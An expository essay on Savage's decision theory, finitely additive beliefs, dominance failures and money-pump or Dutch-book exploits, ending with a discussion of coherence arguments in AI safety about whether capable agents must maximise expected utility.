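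### Sets of states without a probability

Every original event keeps its probability on the larger space, but some sets of added states may have no defined probability. If the continuum hypothesis is true, Ulam's theorem implies that a Savage agent cannot avoid this.

One could use de Finetti's extension result to assign probabilities to the remaining sets. The extended probability would be merely finitely additive and would have a null-cell partition. The agent would again be indifferent between some acts and others that dominate them, and explaining this indifference would require a still larger space, where the same problem would arise. Stinchcombe's solution therefore works only if one gives up the universal domain at some stage. Giving it up on the original space would not have been enough, since λ fails countable additivity as soon as the single integers are events.

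### Consequences that no original state delivers

Utilities are numbers, so we can always extend them to the added states by taking limits. But a consequence is supposed to be something the agent receives, and to take limits of consequences we need to know which ones are close to one another. Savage assumed nothing about closeness. Stinchcombe suggests that he implicitly used the finest topology, in which every function of the consequences is continuous. In that topology, the payments 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on do not approach zero. Wakker's act then has no ordinary consequence at the added states, so we have to add one even for the simplest dominance failure. With the usual notion of closeness between sums of money, the limit is zero.

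The usual notion does not help with the act that pays n dollars at the number n, because no ordinary sum can be its payment at an added state. Suppose we add one ideal consequence, infinite wealth, and give it utility 1, the limit of the earlier utility function as wealth grows. This explains why the agent prefers the act to a guaranteed million dollars. It also explains why the agent would pay nothing for an extra dollar at every number, since infinite wealth plus a dollar is still infinite wealth.

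Stinchcombe's general proposal adds many more consequences, so that every bounded function of the original ones has a continuous extension. The act that pays n dollars and the act that pays n + 1 then have different consequences at every added state, because one ideal sum is even and the other is odd. The agent is indifferent between the acts because both ideal sums have utility 1, but that equality only restates the agent's original indifference. Whether the two payments become equal on the larger space therefore depends on which ideal consequences the theorist adds.

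The agent receives none of these consequences in any original state. If it keeps the act instead of taking a million dollars, and the number is 7, it receives $7. Realistic missing states don't have the right consequences either. If a contract pays n dollars when the machine stops after n tosses, and the machine never stops, the contract pays nothing, even though the limit of the payments is infinite wealth. So even someone who has good reasons to accept a missing state may have to reject the consequence that the construction assigns to it.

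### Trading with unchanged preferences

The extended acts have the same expected utilities as the originals, so the agent ranks them in the same order and accepts the same trades. The agent still loses 40 cents on Adams's bets and 4 utils in the two-trade pump whenever the true state is one of the original states, the ordinary integers.

A defender can reply that, on the larger state space, Adams's bets do not lose in every state the agent considers possible, and all bettors lose in some states. The agent gives probability 1/2 to an added state in which it would win 50 cents. A trader who is certain that an ordinary integer will come up disagrees with the agent about the facts, and the agent's loss would show at most that the trader was right. A Dutch book is supposed to reveal a fault that the agent could find by examining its own beliefs.

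This defence requires the agent to believe that perhaps no ordinary integer will come up. But de Finetti wanted λ to be available to someone who is certain that an integer will win and has no reason to favor any of them. On the larger space, the event corresponding to "some integer comes up" includes all the added states, and the event that an *ordinary* integer comes up has probability 0. The agent therefore satisfies Howson's rule that a conjunction of countably many certainties is certain, but only because it is certain that every ordinary ticket will lose, which a ticket buyer in de Finetti's lottery would not believe.

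One could instead treat the added states as shorthand for integers too large for anyone to announce. The agent would then be safe from the two-trade pump in practice, because every announcer has some limit, but that limit would protect the agent even without the added states.

The choice of state space matters in practice when the agent learns that the true state is an original one. This is new information only on the larger space, where it changes what Adams's agent should do. Given that an ordinary integer comes up, the number n has probability 1/2ⁿ, as in the coin lottery. Bet 1 still pays 25 cents but now has an expected cost of 45 cents, so the agent refuses it and every later bet for the same reason. In Dubins's example, this information lowers the probability of heads to 1/3 before the announcement. The gamble is then worth 40 utils from the start, so the agent refuses to exchange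 it for the prize.

An agent with beliefs λ does not have this remedy, because it gives probability 0 to the event that an ordinary integer comes up. It therefore cannot update on that event by dividing probabilities, and Savage's postulates do not determine its preferences given that event.

Adding states can therefore make the agent's trades reasonable by its own standards, if it doubts whether the true state is among the original ones. Adding them does not protect an agent without this doubt. If the agent knows that someone will announce an ordinary integer but keeps the same preferences, the trader still profits whichever integer is announced.

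## Other repairs and what each gives up

Someone who does not accept the added states can instead change Savage's theory by restricting the events or the acts, adding a postulate, or letting probabilities and utilities take infinitely small values. We can test each change against the same three failures: indifference between Wakker's two acts, the sure loss on Adams's bets, and the two-trade pump.

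### Monotone continuity

Villegas and Kenneth Arrow strengthened the theory with an axiom called monotone continuity. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie, 2016) states it in Arrow's form. Suppose that each of the events C₁, C₂, C₃, … includes the next and that no state belongs to all of them. The axiom then requires that if the agent thinks A more likely than B, then for some i it also thinks A more likely than "B or Cᵢ". Arrow called the axiom a "harmless simplification almost inevitable in the formalization of any real-life problem".

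An agent with beliefs λ violates it. The agent thinks an even number is more likely than an impossible event. But the events "higher than 1", "higher than 2" and so on all have probability 1, so none of them is less likely than an even number.

For a Savage agent, the axiom implies countable additivity:

1. Let E₁, E₂, E₃, … be disjoint events with union E, and let Rₙ be what remains of E without the first n of them. By finite additivity, P(E) = P(E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) + P(Rₙ).
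2. Each Rₙ includes the next, and no state belongs to all of them.
3. Because P is convex-ranged, there is an event A with any small probability ε we choose. The agent thinks A more likely than the empty event, so by monotone continuity it also thinks A more likely than some Rₙ. From that n onwards, P(Rₙ) is below ε.
4. P(Rₙ) therefore tends to 0, and P(E) equals the infinite sum P(E₁) + P(E₂) + P(E₃) + ….

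Conversely, if P is countably additive, the probabilities of the events Cᵢ tend to 0. They eventually fall below the difference between P(A) and P(B), so the axiom holds.

Because the agent's beliefs are then countably additive, all three failures disappear, although the dispute about uncountable partitions remains.

Liu adds the axiom to Savage's system as an eighth postulate, P8, stated in terms of bets. If the agent finds a bet on each event in a growing sequence no better than a bet on B, it must find a bet on the union of those events no better either. A matching condition covers shrinking sequences.

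Liu reports that a countably additive theory would still need P7, although Savage suspected that it hardly would, and cites an example by Seidenfeld and Schervish. In a variant of their example, a spinner picks a number between 0 and 1, and every act pays less than a dollar. The agent values an act at its expected payment plus a bonus, the limit of 2ᵏ times the probability that the act pays at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ dollars. (We admit only acts for which this quantity stays bounded. If it has no limit, we can choose a value as we did for λ.) Simple acts get no bonus, because each has a highest payment, which is less than a dollar. But the act that pays the number picked gets a bonus of one dollar, since it pays at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ with probability 1/2ᵏ. The agent values it at $1.50 and prefers it to a guaranteed 99 cents, although its expected payment is 50 cents. These preferences satisfy P1 to P6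 and yield a countably additive probability, but they violate P7 and do not maximise expected utility.

### The conflict with Savage's domain

Monotone continuity is compatible with P1 to P7 if the events are, for example, the Borel sets of the spinner's dial. It is not compatible with them on a universal domain if the continuum hypothesis is true, because Ulam's theorem then rules out beliefs that are both countably additive and convex-ranged.

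Restricting the events does not remove the conflict if there are only countably many states. P6 lets us divide the states into finitely many events that are each as unlikely as we like. List the states as s₁, s₂, s₃, …. Choose an event with probability below 1/4 that contains s₁, an event with probability below 1/8 that contains s₂, and so on. Every state belongs to at least one of these events, yet their probabilities add up to less than 1/2, which countable additivity forbids. If we remove from each event whatever belongs to an earlier one, a trader can use them for Adams's bets, so an agent that satisfies P6 on a countable state space is always open to that sure loss.

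Mackenzie keeps countable state spaces by giving up P6 and allowing atoms, which are events of positive probability that cannot be split into less likely parts of positive probability. His theorem derives a unique countably additive probability from the agent's ranking of events. Besides monotone continuity, it requires that for each atom there are three disjoint events, each made up of less likely atoms and at least as likely as the original atom.

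For example, suppose a parcel that has not yet arrived always has probability p of arriving in the next hour. Mackenzie's condition holds when p is at most 1/4. If p is greater than 1/2, the parcel is more likely to arrive in any given hour than in all later hours combined. An agent with p = 0.6 therefore ranks all events in the same order as an agent with p = 0.7, so the ranking alone does not determine p.

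### Restricting events without the axiom

A probability defined on a σ-algebra can be countably additive but need not be. For example, let w be a probability on the Borel sets that gives probability 1 to every interval from 0 to 1/n. The average of w and length is also defined on the Borel sets, but it is only finitely additive.

An agent with these beliefs respects strict dominance, because it has no null-cell partition. Suppose one act pays s cents more than another at every number s. The average gain is half a cent under length. Under w it is zero, because the gain becomes arbitrarily small near 0. The agent values the improvement at a quarter of a cent, so it strictly prefers the better act.

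Adams's bets still guarantee a loss on the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2 and so on, whose probabilities of 1/4, 1/12, 1/24 and so on add up to only 1/2. For each interval, the trader offers a bet that pays the agent the interval's probability in dollars whatever happens and costs the agent 90 cents if the number falls in that interval. Every bet has a positive expected gain, starting with 2.5 cents, about 0.83 cents and about 0.42 cents, but together the bets pay 50 cents and cost 90, so the agent loses 40 cents wherever the number falls.

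The two-trade pump also works. The agent thinks the number is at most 1/2 with probability 3/4, since this event has length 1/2 and probability 1 under w. Sort the numbers into groups:

| Group | Lower part | Upper part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 to 1/4 | 3/4 to 7/8 |
| 3 | 1/16 to 1/8 | 7/8 to 15/16 |

Later groups continue the pattern, and the number 1 can join any of them. The two parts of each group have the same length, and both are null under w. Whichever group the agent hears, its probability that the number is at most 1/2 falls to 1/2. The agent will buy a ticket for 74 cents that pays a dollar if the number is at most 1/2, then sell it back for 51 cents after hearing the group, losing 23 cents in every state.

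Restricting the events does not guarantee strict dominance either. An agent whose beliefs are given by w alone would assign zero value to the extra s cents. The restriction makes beliefs that respect strict dominance possible, but monotone continuity or some other condition is still needed to rule out the others.

### Allowing only simple acts

Wakker confirmed that strict dominance holds among simple acts, which are acts with finitely many outcomes, so a theory that compares only simple acts avoids the dominance failure. Gaifman and Liu think such a theory is sufficient, because they take the purpose of decision theory to be guiding choices among finitely many options that have finitely many consequences altogether.

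Gaifman and Liu remove two other assumptions. Savage needed countable unions of events to derive probabilities, and he admitted that this seemed peculiar in a theory of finitely additive probability. Gaifman and Liu derive the probabilities on any Boolean algebra, a collection of events closed under complements and finite unions. Savage also assumed a constant act for every consequence, while they need only two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other. A traveller whose flight may be cancelled therefore doesn't have to evaluate arriving by plane when there is no flight.

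Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, likewise considers simple acts the most meaningful empirically. He thinks the main problem with Savage's axioms is that they require the agent to rank all acts. His own theorem requires a ranking only of the simple acts, any other acts the theorist chooses to include, and certain truncated versions of those others. All the included acts must have finite expected utility. Utility can then be unbounded, but unbounded utility exposes even countably additive agents to McGee's bets. If the theorist includes the acts that pay 1/n and 1/(n + 1) dollars, the dominance failure also returns.

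Both sure losses need only simple acts. Each of Adams's bets has two possible results, and so does any selection of them, even an infinite one, because the agent receives a fixed total and pays 90 cents if the winning number is covered. In the two-trade pump, the prize has one possible result and the gamble has two. An agent with beliefs λ therefore accepts the same trades.

Gaifman and Liu's view of the theory's purpose suggests a reply. If the theory covers only finitely many options, it need not cover infinitely many bets or questions with infinitely many answers.

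Writing alone, however, Liu calls it a double standard to assume that agents have unlimited powers of deduction and then reject an offer of infinitely many bets as unrealistic. This objection is weaker against a theory that limits both acts and events to what an actual decision requires. It still applies if the theory permits λ as a belief, because λ is a belief about infinitely many possible numbers.

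### A theorem for both kinds of additivity

Abdellaoui and Wakker also limit their theorem to simple acts, but they do not commit themselves to either kind of additivity. They keep P1 to P5 and replace P6 with two weaker conditions:

- **Archimedeanity.** There is no infinite sequence of disjoint, equally likely events that are not null.
- **Solvability.** Suppose that improving an act on some event turns it from worse than g to better than g. Then improving it on some part of that event makes it exactly as good as g.

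If solvability holds on an algebra of events, the agent maximises expected utility exactly when it satisfies P1 to P5 and Archimedeanity. The probability is unique, and it is countably additive exactly when the preferences also satisfy set continuity, which is monotone continuity stated in terms of preferences. Set continuity concerns a sequence of bets that yield a consequence γ on a shrinking event and a worse consequence β otherwise. If no state belongs to all the shrinking events, it requires any act better than β to be better than at least one of the bets.

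The theorem covers some finite state spaces, such as a lottery with a million equally likely tickets, where none of the three failures can arise. It also covers some infinite spaces without convex range. In one of Abdellaoui and Wakker's examples, the states are the rational numbers from 0 up to 1, and the events are finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints. The probability of an interval is its length, so only rational probabilities occur.

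The probability in this example is not countably additive, although it looks like ordinary length. We can put the first rational number in an interval shorter than 1/4, the second in one shorter than 1/8 and so on. These intervals cover all the states, but their total length is below 1/2, so a trader can offer Adams's bets. If the irrational numbers are states too, intervals this short cannot cover all the states, and length is countably additive. The states a theory leaves out therefore matter, as well as the events it includes.

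### Strict dominance as a postulate

Li and Yang's theorem shows that strict dominance can be inconsistent with Savage's postulates. A shorter proof for λ uses Wakker's acts f and g, where f pays 1/n dollars at the number n and g pays 1/(n + 1) dollars.

1. For any whole number N, let h pay $2 at the numbers from 1 to N and 2/N dollars at every later number. It pays more than f at every number, so strict dominance implies that the agent prefers h to f.
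2. The act h is simple, and its expected value is 2/N because the first N numbers together have probability zero. We can make N as large as we like, so f is worse than every fixed positive sum.
3. Each consequence of g is a fixed positive sum. By P7, f is therefore no better than g.
4. But f pays more than g at every number, so strict dominance implies that f is better than g.

Dropping P7 is not enough, because strict dominance still conflicts with P6. By strict dominance, f is better than receiving nothing. P6 then requires that the states can be divided into finitely many parts so that f is also better than each bet that pays $1 on a single part. At least one part has a positive probability p, so the bet on it is worth p dollars. But by step 2, f is worse than that bet, which contradicts what P6 requires.

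*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* suggests weakening P2 or P4 instead, which means giving up expected utility. In a comment there, Li says he does not know whether strict dominance is compatible with the best-known theory of this kind. Mark Machina and David Schmeidler published that theory in 1992. As Stinchcombe describes it, the agent's preferences depend only on the probability each act gives to each consequence.

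The two are incompatible for an agent with beliefs λ. Shifting a set of integers down by one does not change its probability under λ, so f and g are equally likely to pay a sum in any given set. An agent that considers only these probabilities must be indifferent between f and g, whether or not it maximises expected utility.

Strict dominance does not prevent the sure losses, even where it is consistent with the remaining postulates, because the bets and trades involve only simple acts, and the agent already respects dominance among those.

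### Infinitely small values

Under strict dominance, f is better than nothing but worse than every positive sum of money, so no real number can represent its value. Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, proposes using the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small ones. His example is a bet in which you pay $1,000 if a die lands on its edge and nothing happens otherwise. If that event has probability zero, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent to the bet, although the bet can only lose money.

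For λ, we can use Loeb's lottery with an infinite number H of tickets and omit the rounding. The expected advantage of f over g is then 1/(H + 1) dollars, which is infinitely small but positive, so the agent strictly prefers f.

P6 must be dropped, because no finite division of the states has only infinitely unlikely parts. Molnar weakens it to allow a division into countably many events and keeps the other six postulates. His theorem is false as stated, because every ordinary Savage agent also satisfies the weaker condition (one can add empty events to a finite division) but has no events of infinitely small positive probability. He also cannot keep P7 if he wants strict dominance for the lottery with H tickets. The act f is still worth less than every fixed positive sum, and so less than each consequence of g, which means P7 would make f no better than g.

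One can get the same result without hyperreal numbers. Suppose the agent ranks acts by their expected value under λ and breaks ties by their expected value in the coin lottery. Its preferences are then transitive, unlike when it broke ties by dominance.

| Act | Value under λ | Value in the coin lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 1/n dollars | 0 | about 69 cents |
| Pays 1/(n + 1) dollars | 0 | about 39 cents |
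| Pays nothing at 1, $1 at 2 and 1/n dollars afterwards | 0 | about 32 cents |

The agent can compare any two acts, its preferences are transitive, and it strictly prefers any act that is better at every number. It satisfies P1 to P5 but neither P6 nor P7. *Lexicographic-Order Preservation and Stochastic Dominance* (1995) develops a general theory of such preferences for any fixed finite number of levels.

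For this agent, only the empty event is null. *Generalized Qualitative Probability* (2014) requires this by strengthening P3 so that the agent ranks consequences in the same order given any non-empty event. It also suggests treating null events as having infinitely small positive probability.

Infinitely small values do not prevent either sure loss. They change the expected gain from each of Adams's bets, which is 2.5 cents for the first, by at most an infinitely small amount, so the agent still accepts them all and loses 40 cents whichever ordinary integer comes up. In Dubins's example, its probability of heads still falls from 1/2 to a value infinitely close to 1/3 after any ordinary number, so it still loses 4 utils on the two trades.

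### What counts as an event

Someone who counts every set of states as an event, like Savage, cannot add monotone continuity without rejecting the continuum hypothesis. Infinitely small values suit this view best, because they let every possible state matter without excluding any event. But they leave the agent open to both sure losses.

In ordinary probability theory, an event is anything that can be built from simple measurements by countable operations. For example, the event that a spinner stops exactly at the top is the limit of the events that it stops within a tenth of a turn of it, a hundredth, a thousandth, and so on. On this view, monotone continuity is a natural requirement, because it makes the agent's belief about the limit agree with its beliefs about the approximations. Liu recommends assuming countable additivity by default and weakening it to finite additivity only where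 a problem requires it.

One can also think of an event as something with a finite description, which fits Gaifman and Liu's Boolean algebras. Suppose each event concerns only finitely many tosses of a coin, and the states are all infinite sequences of heads and tails. By the compactness argument for the Stone space, infinitely many disjoint, non-empty events of this kind cannot cover all the states. For example, the events "the first heads comes on toss n" leave out the all-tails sequence. If the agent bets only on such events, neither Adams's bets nor the two-trade pump can lose in every state, and finite additivity already implies countable additivity.

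Under this repair, "heads will come up eventually" is not an event, so it has no probability. If someone removes the all-tails sequence because it seems impossible, the remaining events cover every state and the sure losses can return. Limiting events to those settled by finitely many tosses therefore protects the agent only if the state space keeps sequences that seem impossible.

| Repair | Wakker's acts | Adams's bets | Two-trade pump | What it gives up |
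|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-algebra with monotone continuity | Strict preference | No sure loss | No sure loss for countably many answers | Universal domain (under the continuum hypothesis), countable state spaces and λ |
| Monotone continuity with atoms | Strict preference | No sure loss | No sure loss for countably many answers | P6 and λ |
| σ-algebra alone | Depends on the beliefs | Sure loss possible | Sure loss possible | Universal domain |
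| Simple acts only | Not compared | Sure loss possible | Sure loss possible | Acts with infinitely many consequences |
| Strict dominance as a postulate | Strict preference | Sure loss possible | Sure loss possible | P6 and P7, if the agent keeps λ |
| Infinitely small values | Strict preference | Sure loss possible | Sure loss possible | P6 and P7, if the agent keeps λ |
| Finitely describable events and simple acts, with all consistent states | Not compared | No sure loss | No sure loss | Infinite combinations of events |
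| Larger state space | Indifference, with dominance only on a null event | Gain at the added states | No second trade at the added states | Universal domain on the new space, and the view that the original states were exhaustive |

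## What the results mean for coherence arguments about agents

Writers on AI safety use coherence arguments to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave. A capable enough agent, they argue, will not let others exploit it, so it will act as if it maximises expected utility. People who discuss this argument often run together three claims:

- An agent that satisfies axioms such as Savage's acts as if it maximises expected utility.
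- Others can exploit an agent that does not maximise expected utility.
- Nobody can exploit an agent that does.

The dominance failure and the sure losses are consistent with Savage's representation theorem. Deriving them even requires the theorem, because it determines how a Savage agent values the acts and bets involved. Every agent in the examples maximises expected utility, so the results have no direct implications for agents that don't.

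The results limit the claim that expected-utility maximisers are safe from exploitation. An agent that trades only when it strictly prefers to is safe unless the number of trades has no upper limit or the agent learns the answer to a question with infinitely many possible answers. These exceptions matter because the threat of exploitation is a reason to maximise expected utility only if doing so removes the threat.

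### Yudkowsky's argument

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a well-known version of the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, someone prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. He then accepts a free swap to onions and another to mushrooms, so he ends up with mushrooms again and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the mushroom slice and the penny would have been strictly better.

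Yudkowsky's example for expected utility adapts an experiment by Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No expected-utility maximiser has both preferences, because the second choice is a 50% chance of facing the first. Yudkowsky uses a switch to exploit a player who has both. If a coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or the 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. The switch starts at A. The player pays a penny to move it to B before the toss and, if the coin lands tails, pays another penny to move it back.

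The two-trade pump against Dubins's agent has the same form as Yudkowsky's, but Dubins's agent maximises expected utility throughout, and Yudkowsky's player does not. A pump can exploit an expected-utility maximiser if it uses an announcement that could name any whole number, but Yudkowsky's switch cannot, because a coin toss has only two outcomes.

Yudkowsky describes his demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and says the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. The simplest version of the theorem assumes finitely many sets of circumstances and finitely many policies, which the agent may also mix at random. A policy is undominated if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. Under these assumptions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives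 every set of circumstances a positive probability.

This version supports the claims that expected-utility maximisers are safe from exploitation and that everyone else can be exploited. However, its theorem requires positive probabilities, and Savage's axioms force an agent with countably many states to give each state probability zero. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not apply to such an agent.

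### Shah's and Thornley's objections

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, grants that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility pursues a dominated strategy, but he denies that we can infer from this whether the agent has goals. For any behaviour, we can define a utility function that gives the agent one unit of utility each time it does exactly that and none otherwise, so even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility function. Shah concludes that predicting goal-directed AI requires other premises, such as facts about what people will want to build. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments do give a reason to expect goals.

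The philosopher Elliott Thornley goes further than Shah. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Savage's theorem and the similar theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derive expected utility from axioms without reference to exploitation. Dutch book arguments constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences in general. The complete class theorem assumes that preferences are transitive and complete, where completeness means that the agent can compare any two options.

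Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still has none if someone adds a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. She therefore cannot rank the two, so her preferences are incomplete and she cannot be an expected-utility maximiser. A trader might get her to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone.

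She can protect herself by following the rule of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has the album, she keeps it. Thornley argues that if she knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them, following the rule never requires her to act against a strict preference.

Dubins's agent can follow such a rule only by acting against a strict preference. Applied to the agent's original values, the rule forbids the second trade, which returns the gamble the agent turned down, minus the fees. But by then the agent strictly prefers to make that trade. It could instead refuse the first exchange, but it values that exchange at 3 utils. In this respect, an agent with incomplete preferences can be better protected than one that maximises expected utility.

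Shah replied to Thornley with a small theorem. If an agent will pay to move between some of finitely many possible worlds, and no series of moves can bring it back to where it started with less money, then its strict preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that an agent can have preferences without cycles and still not maximise expected utility. By the end they largely agreed about the mathematics, but they still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error by not mentioning completeness. Thornley's list of passages he says contain the error includes one from Shah's post.

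### Li's argument

Li's result concerns the converse, whether an agent that maximises expected utility respects dominance. In a comment on Thornley's post, Li writes that the situation is worse than Thornley says, because avoiding dominated strategies does not require an agent to maximise expected utility, and an agent that does maximise it in Savage's framework can still fail to respect dominance. The second claim is correct for acts with infinitely many consequences, given the set-theoretic assumptions behind the theorem, but not for simple acts.

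Yudkowsky argues mainly that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximizing expected utility, and Shah accepted that step. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* is therefore not quite right to describe Yudkowsky as arguing that coherence guarantees dominance, or Shah as denying that deviations from expected utility lead to dominated strategies. Li's theorem is more effective against a popular summary of the argument, in which coherence implies expected utility and expected utility rules out exploitation.

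Li starts from Savage because Savage derives probabilities, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take them as given. Li concludes that the gap lies "upstream" of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. But the gap need not carry over to that theorem, because its standard form concerns lotteries with finitely many prizes, and the acts that correspond to such lotteries are simple.

Li then argues that defenders of coherence must either keep the universal domain, in which case dominance fails, or restrict it and give up the claim that coherence dictates preferences over all possible strategies. The restriction is a smaller concession than this suggests. Any description of an act is a finite string of symbols, so only countably many acts can be described, but there are uncountably many acts even if the states are the integers and there are only two prizes. No agent, however general its intelligence,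 could consider each of them individually, and an argument about how agents will behave needs to cover only the acts that someone could offer them. Li regards it as an open question whether the relevant state space is effectively infinite.

Li labels his conclusions about AI "speculative". One concerns value learning, in which a system infers what someone wants from how they behave. He suggests that if the system fits an expected-utility model to the behaviour, it may infer that the person is indifferent between two acts even when one is better in every state. This would require a model with both merely finitely additive probabilities and acts with infinitely many consequences. Models fitted to data normally use countably additive probabilities, which respect strict dominance. A computer may still treat two slightly different acts as equal, but only because it rounds its results.

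Li also suggests that such an agent could, under some conditions, accept dominated trades while carrying out a plan. His theorem gives this little support, because an indifferent agent can decline to trade. The two-trade pump is better evidence because the agent strictly prefers to make each trade, but it depends on a question with infinitely many possible answers.

### Agents with finitely many outcomes and trades

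Actual agents can distinguish only finitely many outcomes, make finitely many trades and receive finitely many different answers. For example, a system that stores each result as a 64-bit number can distinguish at most 2⁶⁴ results. None of the three failures can affect an actual agent, because strict dominance holds when there are finitely many outcomes, and both sure losses need infinitely many possible bets or answers.

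This also weakens Li's conclusion that pressure toward coherence need not produce agents that resist exploitation. Training and competition can penalise only losses that agents actually suffer, and those losses come from finitely many trades. Such pressure could well produce agents that are safe from every trade they will ever face. It would not make their beliefs countably additive, because an agent may never lose anything by lacking this property.

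### Countable additivity as a further norm

An advocate of coherence arguments who wants them to cover infinite decisions can require countably additive beliefs. Savage and de Finetti did not require this, but the advocate has a reason to. If exploitability counts against preferences that violate expected utility, it should also count against beliefs that lead an expected-utility maximiser to lose money in two trades. Countably additive beliefs rule out the loss that Dubins's agent suffers.

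The advocate then has to take questions with infinitely many answers seriously. Critics can respond by raising questions with uncountably many answers, or Satan's apple, which harms agents whatever their beliefs. The advocate also has to admit that Savage's axioms are not enough to secure dominance. The philosophical point of *Savage Without Monotonicity* is that separating an agent's beliefs from its tastes does not by itself secure dominance, so an argument about ideal decisions should state which extra principle secures it.

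### Whether the fault lies in the beliefs

Stinchcombe writes that economists do not want to model markets with agents whom others can money-pump. He blames finitely additive beliefs, because without countable additivity there are pumps for expected-utility preferences "or any of their generalizations". He explains that the more general theories include expected utility as a special case, so they trivially include agents that a trader can pump. This leaves open whether an agent whose preferences depart from expected utility could avoid being pumped.

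The answer is no, at least for rank-dependent utility. Suppose an agent has the beliefs in Dubins's example but weights the better outcome by the square of its probability. The gamble pays 60 utils on tails and nothing on heads. Before the agent hears the number, tails has probability 1/2, so the gamble is worth 1/4 × 60 = 15 utils. Afterwards, tails has probability 2/3, so the gamble is worth 4/9 × 60, or about 26.7 utils.

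A trader offers this agent a prize of 20 utils in exchange for the gamble and charges 2 utils per trade. The agent accepts because 18 is more than 15. After hearing the number, it takes the gamble back because 26.7 − 4 = 22.7 is more than 18. Like the expected-utility maximiser, it ends up 4 utils worse off in every state than if it had kept the gamble. The trader can do this to an agent with any weighting that strictly increases with probability, by choosing a prize between the gamble's two values and keeping the fees small.

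Changing how the agent weighs probabilities therefore doesn't stop the pump, but making its beliefs countably additive does. This supports Stinchcombe's diagnosis that the beliefs are the cause. He also notes that repairing the beliefs doesn't stop any pumps that come from unequal weighting, such as Yudkowsky's switch. But the problem can still be traced to Savage's axioms, because on a countable state space every agent that satisfies them has beliefs that are finitely but not countably additive.

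### Savage's theorem and finite agents

An agent with finitely many states avoids the failures, but Savage's argument that agents maximise expected utility doesn't apply to it, because no such agent satisfies P6. Suppose the states are the six faces of a fair die, and an agent prefers a bet that pays $1 on 1, 2 or 3 to a bet that pays $1 on 1 or 2. P6 requires that we can divide the faces into events so small that changing either bet on any one of them, even to a payment of $100, leaves this preference unchanged. But the smallest possible event is a single face, and the agent would prefer the second bet if it also paid $100 on a 6.

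Without P6 or something like it, an agent's judgments of likelihood may not match any probability at all. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) cites a 1959 proof of this by Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg. Suppose exactly one of five horses will win a race, and an agent makes these comparisons:

| Less likely to include the winner | More likely to include the winner |
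|---|---|
| D | A and C |
| B and C | A and D |
| A and E | C and D |
| A, C and D | B and E |

The agent can rank all the other groups of horses so that its bets for a single prize satisfy P1 to P5. But no assignment of probabilities fits the table. Each entry on the left would have to be less probable than the one beside it, so the left column would have a smaller total than the right. The totals must be equal, however, because each column contains A, C and D twice and B and E once.

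A trader can exploit this agent in four exchanges. Suppose the agent holds a one-dollar ticket on each group in the left column and will pay a cent to exchange any of them for a ticket on the group beside it, whatever other tickets it has. After the exchanges, the agent has paid 4 cents for tickets that pay the same as the old ones: $2 if A, C or D wins and $1 if B or E wins.

For finite agents, the threat of exploitation can thus partly replace P6 in Savage's theorem. De Finetti's theorem generalizes this, but it concerns prices for bets. The argument assumes that the agent values each ticket independently of the others it holds, an assumption Savage did not need.

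One could instead give the agent more states, for example by adding a spinner to the race. P6 can then hold, but there are infinitely many states, so whether the agent's beliefs are countably additive is open again. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* treats the need for a rich enough set of events as a structural assumption, not a standard of rationality. On this view, violating P6 does not make an agent irrational, but the agent's preferences may fit many probabilities and utilities, or none. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option above $600,000. If no options fall in between, his choices are consistent with valuing a life at either $510,000 or $590,000.

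Abdellaoui and Wakker's theorem covers some finite agents without P6, but it requires solvability, which the horse race violates. If B is more likely to win than A, solvability requires some part of the event "B wins" to be exactly as likely as "A wins", but "B wins" is a single state, so its only smaller part is the empty event.
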